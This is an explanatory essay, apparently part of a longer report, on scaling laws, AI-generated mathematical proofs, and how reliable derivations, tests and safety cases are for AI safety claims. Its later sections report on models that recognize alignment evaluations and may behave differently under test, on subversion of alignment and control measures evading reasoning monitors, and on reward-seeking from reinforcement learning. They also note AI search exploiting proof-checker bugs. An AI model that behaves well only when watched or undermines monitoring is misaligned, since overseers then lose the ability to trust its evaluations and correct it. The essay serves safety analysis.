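Scaling laws have made impressive predictions for a fixed training recipe. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But developers have to refit the laws when they change the recipe. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience of training models, notes that practitioners understand many of the details well enough to use them but not to explain them in theory.

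### Deriving the exponents

Several theorists have tried to explain the exponents. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed that the exponent for model size is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. An exponent of 0.34 would mean d is about 12, while Kaplan and colleagues' original exponent of 0.076, from a formula without the constant E, would mean it is about 53. Both values are consistent with the theory unless someone measures d separately, which is difficult for text.

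Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* avoids this free parameter. A language model has to represent many more features than a layer has units, so the features overlap and interfere. This interference causes a part of the loss that is inversely proportional to the width. The layers reduce error mainly by averaging, so another part of the loss is inversely proportional to the depth.

If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width. Both parts of the loss then fall as N^(−1/3), close to the fitted exponents of 0.34 and 0.35. The agreement is encouraging, but the fits came before the derivation. A stronger test would be to predict the exponent for a new architecture before anyone measures it.

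### A break in the trend

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzes the figures. From 2022 until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier trend from February to November would have overestimated the loss by about 0.10, more than its whole decline over the previous three years.

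If the training recipe stays fixed and computation grows by the same factor each year, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall by less each year. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, ten times the computation removes about 30 percent of the gap between the loss and the irreducible loss E. If computation grew tenfold every year, the loss would fall by about 30 percent of the original gap in the first year, 21 percent in the second and 15 percent in the third. Faster progress would require faster growth in computation or a better recipe.

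Both may have happened at OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power almost at once. This account fits the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

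Some of the change could also be an artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and it may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer could have distorted the slow decline before 2026, and therefore the ratio of 7.1, but it was introduced too early to cause the break.

The break doesn't refute the scaling laws. A scaling law relates loss to parameters, data and computation, while METR's lines plot progress against the date. Progress over time also depends on how quickly a company spends money and improves its methods. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the computation in these laws is an abstract quantity, and that the actual resources needed to reach it depend on efficiency. Efficiency changes quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*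 collects three estimates in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

Small experiments can also miss an improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or even do harm in small models and become valuable only in large ones. A law fitted to small runs with the old method does not show this. It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate a scaling law for one recipe over several orders of magnitude, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but much riskier to extrapolate a trend over time by even a year.

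Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a loss forecast doesn't show which abilities will appear at which loss.

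### What theorems have contributed

Classical theorems have influenced the design of optimizers more than the choice of their settings. In 2011 John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer designed AdaGrad to satisfy a proved bound for convex problems. It gives each parameter its own step size, an idea that RMSProp and Adam adapted for neural networks. The paper that introduced Adam included a convergence theorem, but the proof was wrong. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues constructed a simple convex problem on which Adam fails to converge. They also proposed a corrected version, but most developers kept using the original or AdamW, a variant with a different form of weight decay.

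Shampoo, another optimizer introduced with a proved bound, won one of the two tracks of the AlgoPerf competition in 2024, training models about 28 percent faster than a well-tuned baseline. Both optimizers' theorems cover convex problems, and training a neural network is not one. The proofs helped researchers invent good methods, but engineers adopted them because of experimental results. The generalization bounds discussed earlier have had less effect, since developers can measure error on held-out data. The central flow is still mainly a research tool.

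Differential privacy is the clearest case of a theorem that applies fully to the networks people train. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Martín Abadi and colleagues showed in 2016 how to train neural networks with differential privacy. At each step, the software shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds up the gradients and then adds Gaussian noise. The length limit keeps any single example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the effect it does have. The proof relies only on the length limit and the noise, both of which the software enforces, so it doesn't require the loss to be convex, the network to be wide or the data to follow any particular distribution.

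In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, using differential privacy. The guarantee has ε = 2 and a negligible δ, and it applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that has a 1 in 1,000 chance when a given sequence is left out of training has at most about a 7.4 in 1,000 chance when it is included. The noise added during training makes the model less capable, and Google compared its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Experiments could not replace the theorem, because an attack that fails to extract a sequence doesn't rule out a better attack.

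| Prediction | Kind of argument | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight variance of 2/n keeps signals steady in ReLU networks | calculation for random weights | deep networks since 2015 | standard practice |
| The best learning rate carries over between widths (µP) | limit theorem; also a short heuristic argument | 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters | holds with suitable weight decay; an assumption behind it fails early in training |
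| The best learning rate carries over between depths with a factor of 1/L | heuristic argument | transformers of different depths | holds; 1/√L does worse |
| The best model size grows as C^0.73 | empirical law | Chinchilla against Gopher | wrong |
| Parameters and data should grow equally | empirical law | Chinchilla against Gopher | holds for the cost of training alone |
| GPT-4's final loss | empirical law | forecast from runs with at most 1/10,000 of the computation | accurate |
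| Loss falls as N^(−1/3) | heuristic argument | earlier fits | agrees, but after the fact |
| OpenAI's loss falls by 0.022 a year | trend over time | models since February 2026 | too slow by a factor of seven |
| Adam converges on convex problems | published theorem with a faulty proof | counterexample of 2018 | false, but Adam is still in wide use |
| Private training limits what a model reveals about one record | theorem | conditions enforced by the software | holds, at a high cost in performance |

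## What proof now costs, and how unproved beliefs have fared

Theorists have often settled for approximations because proofs took too long. Mathematicians took 37 years to prove the physicists' value for the capacity of the binary perceptron, which is too long for people who train networks to wait. During 2026, AI made proofs much quicker and cheaper. It also resolved dozens of well-known conjectures within a few months, showing how some long-held but unproved beliefs turned out.

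### The price of a proof

Kearns and Roth, who work on the theory of machine learning, used AI agents to write a mathematical paper in three weeks in the summer of 2025. They estimate that it would normally have taken months.

That October, Ernest Ryu, an optimization theorist then at UCLA, returned to a question about a method Yurii Nesterov invented in 1983. The method is a faster variant of gradient descent in which each step depends partly on the earlier ones. Nobody had proved that on a convex (bowl-shaped) function its steps settle at a minimum instead of oscillating around it forever. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept giving incorrect proofs with useful parts to Ryu, who checked each one and fed the correct parts back. A simplified case took about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days.

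Later systems needed less help. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested an agent that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, about 63 percent of which it considers fully solved. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. But the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, then including them means each of the 372 results cost about 11 times as much.

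It now takes more effort to understand such proofs than to produce them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the 372 problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that she found OpenAI's paper on it unreadable without AI help. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). At one line per second, reading it would take about 200 days without a break.

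In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing its proof, and they expect a flood of unread papers to use up the attention this requires. Their worry about understanding is reasonable, and Thurston would probably have shared it, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that the results are true, because a computer can check a proof before anyone understands it.

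### Theorems about learning

AI has also helped with theorems closer to neural networks, including the one on the binary perceptron. In January 2026 a Lean user, GasStationManager, published a formal proof, written with AI, that stochastic gradient descent converges under classical assumptions (*Theorem Proving for Machine Learning*, 2026). The project also required formalizing the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which the user had never heard of. Specialists have formalized the convergence of Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a generalization bound based on Rademacher complexity.

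Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalML*, turned such proofs into 4,937 exercises for AI provers. Provers from 2025 did much worse on the exercises that needed longer proofs. The systems behind the October results are far stronger, so formalizing the field's textbook theorems is probably no longer a serious obstacle. But most of these theorems are old, and none describes how a large nonlinear network learns from real data.

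### Beliefs that turned out to be false

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n integers add up to zero. A simple algorithm takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network (APSP) takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) writes up and strengthens a proof from an Anthropic model that refutes both hypotheses. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

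The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch had written down the reasons for believing these hypotheses two years earlier, and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The reasons were that many people had failed to find faster algorithms and that each problem was equivalent to some 15 to 20 others. Williams and Williams had shown in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that either all the problems in one such group have algorithms substantially faster than n³ or none does.

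Such equivalences mean that the beliefs are either all true or all false, so twenty equivalent problems are better evidence than one only to the extent that different people attacked them in different ways. The search was also less thorough than it looked. A few specialists had tried nearly the method that worked, but only with some of the known constructions, which did not include the one that succeeds.

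For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM algorithm reduces the step count by less than 2 percent, even if its hidden constant is no worse than the old algorithm's. Halving the count would require an input of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The error therefore made no difference to software, but it affected research, because researchers use these hypotheses to decide which algorithms are not worth looking for.

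The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for some constant c > 0. The evidence was again mostly failed attempts. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time of OpenAI's new algorithm as roughly

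2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, this beats trying all 2ⁿ combinations only when n passes 65,536. The exponent falls to half of n at n = 2²⁵⁶. Programs that solve practical 3-SAT problems rely on structure in the particular formula, so the refutation doesn't affect them either.

In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit integers requires about n log n steps. Mathematicians later found an algorithm that fast, but nobody had proved it optimal. OpenAI's October algorithm takes n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, where the number of 9s is approximate. For numbers with a trillion digits, this saves less than one part in a trillion of the steps.

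A belief may be much further from the truth than its first refutation shows. In October OpenAI also beat n log n for the Fourier transform by a similarly tiny margin. Seven weeks later it proved that the number of linear operations needed is about n√(log n), as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For a million data points, this is about 4.5 times fewer than n log n, ignoring lower-order factors. The exponents for 3SUM and APSP are only upper limits, and nobody knows how much lower they can go.

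OpenAI also proved in November that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps. Many theorists had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2, although Aaronson had never seen a strong argument for it. At n = 10,000, an exponent of 2 gives a step count that is too low by a factor of ten. This error also had little practical effect, because engineers use simpler methods with higher exponents.

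### Beliefs that turned out to be true

The Riemann hypothesis had better support than any of these beliefs. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a certain line, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spaced. Computer calculations had shown that the first 12 trillion or so zeros lie on the line, and André Weil had proved an analogous statement for curves over finite fields in the 1940s. A heuristic argument that treats a number's prime factors like coin flips also supports the hypothesis. Anthropic's proof, which also covers the generalized hypothesis for related functions, means that ARC's estimate for the Liouville function no longer depends on an unproved statement.

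Computed cases alone would not have been enough. The Mertens conjecture, a stronger claim about a similar sum, also held in every case anyone had computed, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. The coin-flip argument had given reason to expect it to fail, because random sums occasionally exceed the limit Mertens proposed.

The proof has little practical effect. Some tests for prime numbers are now guaranteed to work without randomness, but the randomized versions were already fast and reliable.

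Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture of 2002 concerns constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that even if some assignment satisfies 99 percent of the constraints, finding one that satisfies 1 percent can be NP-hard. (The same holds for any other pair of percentages short of 100 and 0, if each variable has enough possible values.) The evidence was mixed. A 2018 theorem had established roughly half of the conjecture, but a 2010 algorithm solved such problems faster than expected, and many experts doubted the conjecture. The proof implies that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for many optimization problems can guarantee better results than the standard one, which engineers were already using.

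In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which states that the permanent of an n × n matrix, unlike the determinant, cannot be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a power of n. Aaronson (2026) explains the conjecture in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

| Belief | Main support before 2026 | Outcome | Size of the error |
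|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | computed zeros, a proved analogue and a heuristic argument | proved | none |
| Unique Games Conjecture | partial results, with many doubters | proved | none |
| VP ≠ VNP | failed attempts to find short calculations | proved | none |
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | failed attempts and equivalent problems | refuted | under 2 percent for a billion numbers, so far |
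| APSP takes about n³ steps | failed attempts and equivalent problems | refuted | under 1 percent for a million points, so far |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps | failed attempts | refuted | grows with n, but very slowly |
| Multiplying integers takes n log n steps | failed attempts | refuted | under one part in a trillion, so far |
| The Fourier transform takes n log n steps | failed attempts since the 1960s | refuted | a factor of about 4.5 for a million points |
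| Multiplying matrices takes about n² steps | steady improvement, but no strong argument | refuted | a factor of 10 at n = 10,000 |

The false beliefs in the table all gave a precise rate, and most had little support beyond the fact that no one had done better. The Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP make coarser claims about which problems are hard. Gasarch now suggests coarser replacements, such as the claim that no algorithm solves 3SUM in substantially fewer than n^1.5 steps. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to trust a rough version of an unproved belief more than an exact one.

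### Why this is not an error rate

Gasarch counts one success in four for the Unique Games Conjecture, 3SUM, APSP and ETH. Applying that fraction, or any other in the table, to heuristics about neural networks would be a mistake, because a belief becomes a famous conjecture only if people can state it exactly and then fail for years to prove or refute it. The year's results are a further selection from those conjectures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, but the problems still open may differ from the ones AI could solve.

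Heuristics about networks also differ in kind from conjectures about all cases. A single counterexample, however rare or contrived, refutes such a conjecture, while a theorist who replaces features with Gaussian variables needs only a good approximation in typical cases. And since experiments on networks are easy to run, theorists can discover many mistakes quickly.

### What a checked proof leaves open

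Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

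Such a mismatch was unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, because whoever proved it did not have to choose the wording of the formal statement. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already written one for Lean's main library, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In the refutation of ETH, the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but this mismatch is harmless because the weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis.

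A statement can also express exactly what its author meant and still not apply to the system in question. The main example in *FormalML*, a version of the descent lemma, requires in its Lean statement that the sharpness stay at or below 1/η, but in the training runs of Cohen, Kaur and colleagues the sharpness typically rose to about 2/η. A computer can verify every line of the proof without detecting this mismatch.

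Rounding is another difference. Eric Vergo, who took part in the same forum discussion as GasStationManager, wrote a small network in Lean that classifies about 93 percent of MNIST digits correctly, and proved three theorems about its gradients. The proofs rely on seven unproved axioms. The theorems are also about real numbers, while the program calculates with rounded ones.

Finally, users have to trust the checker. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, and in July 2026 people found serious bugs in it:

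- Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), it could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process. Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, was safe.
- On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, made with AI assistance. It exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. The developers issued a fix within an hour, according to the postmortem quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

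Kumar's bug could get past comparator. An independently written checker called nanoda did not have that bug, but it had a different one. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both. Mathematicians would rarely write such a proof by accident, but an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might produce one, which is a good reason to use several independent checkers. The developers fixed these bugs before the October and November proofs appeared.

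### Cheap proofs and the choice of assumptions

Theorists who favor rigor can argue that the main excuse for leaving a claim unproved no longer holds. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, anyone with an exact conjecture about an idealized network might as well try to prove it. Berthier's conjectures about the central flow are good candidates, as is the Gaussian assumption in the replica calculations of Barbier and colleagues. Theorists could also use a cheap prover to remove a theorem's assumptions one at a time and see which are necessary. A prover can also show that a claim is false, and 21 percent of the results in OpenAI's release were counterexamples. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence against a conjecture, because about nine in ten of OpenAI's attempts failed.

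The opposing argument is that a prover needs an exact statement, and for trained networks, writing that statement is usually the hard part. Nobody can write down the distribution of text on the internet, or a condition on data that would explain progressive sharpening. Exact specifications for AI systems are similarly hard to write. GasStationManager hopes that formal learning theory will eventually help to verify whole AI systems, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

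The second argument seems stronger for large trained networks. Convergence theorems failed to describe ordinary training because the learning rate was too large for their assumptions, and µP's own theory failed to explain its success because updates stopped aligning with the inputs. The deductions were sound in both cases, so easier or more reliable proofs would not have helped. Researchers found the problems by measuring sharpness and alignment during training, and AI provers could leave them more time for such measurements.

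## How much confidence a derivation can lend to a safety claim

When an assumption behind µP turned out to fail early in training, developers lost little, because they had tested the method by experiment before relying on it. A similar mistake in a safety argument could do serious harm before anyone noticed. People who rely on such an argument therefore need to know how likely it is to be wrong.

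### The flawed-argument calculation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for disasters that are very unlikely but could kill billions of people. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a chance of one in a billion has really calculated its chance if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

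P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The expert's report gives only P(X | A). Even if the expert concludes that the disaster is impossible, so that P(X | A) = 0, the second term can still be positive.

Suppose that a derivation gives a chance of one in a billion that an AI system will fail dangerously. Suppose also that the derivation has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and that the chance of failure is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

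0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the derivation's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better derivation that put the chance at one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged.

A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In mathematics, OpenAI withdrew three of its 372 October results, or 0.8 percent, within four days.

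P(X | not A) is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the flaw is. At the edge of stability, training usually succeeds even though the assumption of the descent lemma fails. But with the random signs of the first section, a 1 percent chance that the signs are correlated would raise the estimate from 6.6 in 100,000 to about 0.7 percent.

Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply the calculation to their own paper. In their example, they revise a report's figure from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that this revision was wrong, the weighted average would be about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

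### What a proof removes

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and a calculation on that model. Any of these can fail, and deep learning has examples of each failure.

| What failed | Example from other sciences | Example from deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, made before anyone knew about radioactive heating | the classical bias-variance trade-off as a guide to neural networks |
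| Model | the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8 because its designers left out a reaction of lithium-7 | convergence theorems that require a small learning rate |
| Calculation | the Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units | the faulty convergence proof for Adam |

A computer-checked proof removes nearly all the risk of a mistake in the calculation, but it does nothing about the theory or the model. In the worked example, suppose that half of the 1 percent is the chance of a mistake in the calculation, and the other half is the chance that the assumptions don't fit the system. If someone replaces the derivation with a checked proof that failure is impossible under the same assumptions, the total becomes

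0.005 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁶

or one in 200,000. The proof has only halved the risk, even though its own failure chance is zero. If the chance of a misfit were one in 100,000, the total would be one in 100 million. Proofs about differential privacy, whose assumptions the software enforces, are closer to this second case. Proofs in guaranteed safe AI, which need a world model, would be closer to the first.

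### Safety reports on particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' main examples are two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Some people feared that they might create a black hole, or a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter.

A 1999 analysis by Arnon Dar and colleagues formed a key part of the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the galaxy, apparently without destroying stars, and the analysis used this to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the calculated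 risk.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Correcting for this gave a limit of one in a trillion per year. The corrected limit was lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but it does show that experts can miss a serious flaw for years.

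For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in 2008:

1. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would decay almost at once.
2. If it did not decay, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced dangerous black holes on Earth.
3. If it were both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

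The second argument matters only if the first is wrong, and the third only if the first two are. Ord and colleagues praise this structure but don't think it settles the matter. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people at risk, P(X | not A) P(not A) must then be at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument that established this.

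Giddings and Mangano's paper gives no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The flawed-argument calculation makes the exact figure irrelevant, but it can't show that the LHC was dangerous. Nobody has a good method for estimating P(X | not A), and it could easily be far below 0.15 percent, since most ways of being wrong about black holes would not destroy the Earth.

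One objection to giving weight to such small chances is that doing so would seem to forbid everything. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection for AI and points out that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. It also defends using rough, disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is a choice that needs an estimate too.

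### What makes a flaw less likely

A second derivation helps if it can fail independently of the first. If each has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about one in 10 million. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 0.1 percent chance of being false, the total risk can't fall below about one in a million.

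Independence is hard to achieve. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent ones would have. Theories of training share assumptions too. Central flow, rod flow and edge flow all describe training without sampling noise, so their agreement is no evidence of how well they apply to small batches.

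A correct prediction made before the measurement is strong evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose a sound argument nearly always gives a correct prediction, and a flawed one does so one time in ten. If the chance of a flaw was 1 percent, a single success reduces it to about 0.1 percent. Fitting known results is weaker evidence, because a theorist can adjust a flawed argument until it fits. Ord and colleagues suggest testing theories of disasters by checking whether they correctly predict the frequency of smaller accidents.

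When an approximation's range of validity is known, the user can check whether a system falls inside it. The ratio 5L/n allows this check for random ReLU networks. There is no such number for trained language models, which seriously weakens any safety argument that depends on an approximation.

Authors' wishes can also distort an argument. People who want to find a system safe tend to choose models that make it look safe, and protesters have the opposite bias. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively, another try to demonstrate a danger, and the two criticize each other's work over several rounds.

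### The limits of testing

Testing avoids many assumptions about how a system works, but it needs an enormous number of trials to support a very small failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This equals 5 percent when pN = ln 20, which is close to 3. After N trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

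p ≤ 3/N

A million clean trials give a limit of 3 in a million. A limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion.

The software engineers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this problem in 1993. Critical aircraft software was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, and by the formula above, confirming that would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation. They also showed that someone who has watched a program run for t hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. A much stronger claim needs other evidence, and they doubted that the other available methods, including formal proof, could supply enough.

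Developers can run many copies of a language model in parallel, so a million trials is realistic. But the formula also requires the trials to resemble actual use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, found in March 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was in an alignment evaluation. Test results also apply only to the model tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason for moving evaluations to second priority, behind research on how training changes behavior.

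Tests and a derivation are worth more together than separately. Return to the derivation with a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and let r be the unknown failure rate if it is. After N clean tests, the flaw contributes about

0.01 × r e^(−rN)

to the total risk. A large r would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and a small r does little harm. The worst case is r = 1/N, where the contribution is 0.01/(eN). With 10,000 clean tests, it is about 4 in 10 million, whatever r is. The same tests alone give a limit of 3 in 10,000, and the derivation alone gives no useful limit when r is unknown. This gain disappears for a flaw that causes failures only after release, however, and a model that behaves well only when tested has such a flaw.

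### Safety cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Safety cases are common in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their writers break the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each.

People who write safety cases rarely estimate P(A). Many instead list "defeaters", specific reasons part of the argument might fail, and try to rule them out. Suppose a safety case cites a million test conversations that a program graded as free of dangerous answers. A user's report of a dangerous answer would count directly against the claim. If the grading program had missed dangerous answers, the evidence would be wrong. If the model had recognized the tests, the evidence could be accurate and still not support the claim.

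Such a list covers only the doubts somebody thought of. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recent safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying.

Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate overall confidence in a safety case from its parts. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods and showed that they can give implausible results. The flawed-argument formula doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to guess P(A) and P(X | not A). The formula is more useful for rejecting a claimed risk of one in a billion than for replacing it with an accurate number.

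In 2024 AISI thought capability evaluations were enough for existing models, because those models could not yet cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), also published by AISI, recommends that developers use safety cases to put their safety frameworks into practice.

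By September 2026 developers were applying the idea to training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring when staff use a model.

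Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) is more specific. To continue safely, it argues, a developer must be able to make four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align and control it or its successors:

- training did not create an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and attacks by testers suggest that the model has no tendency toward it;
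- the model never attempted it while the developer's staff were using it;
- people would detect it in the model's reasoning.

These claims can fail together. If a model can plan subversion without writing down recognizable reasoning, the fourth claim is false, and the evidence for the third is much weaker because monitors may have missed an attempt. The evidence for the first two may also be weaker, to the extent that it comes from reading the model's reasoning. Multiplying four small chances of error would therefore greatly understate the risk.

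Outside checks should help with biases and oversights. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo began a pilot in November 2026 in which they will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine all four areas. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR, Goodfire and Transluce as participants.

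### Predicting what reinforcement learning favors

The first of Apollo's four claims is about training, so a theory of training could help support it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Some safety researchers worry that this will produce reward-seekers, models that habitually think about how to get a high score and act on that instead of just doing the task.

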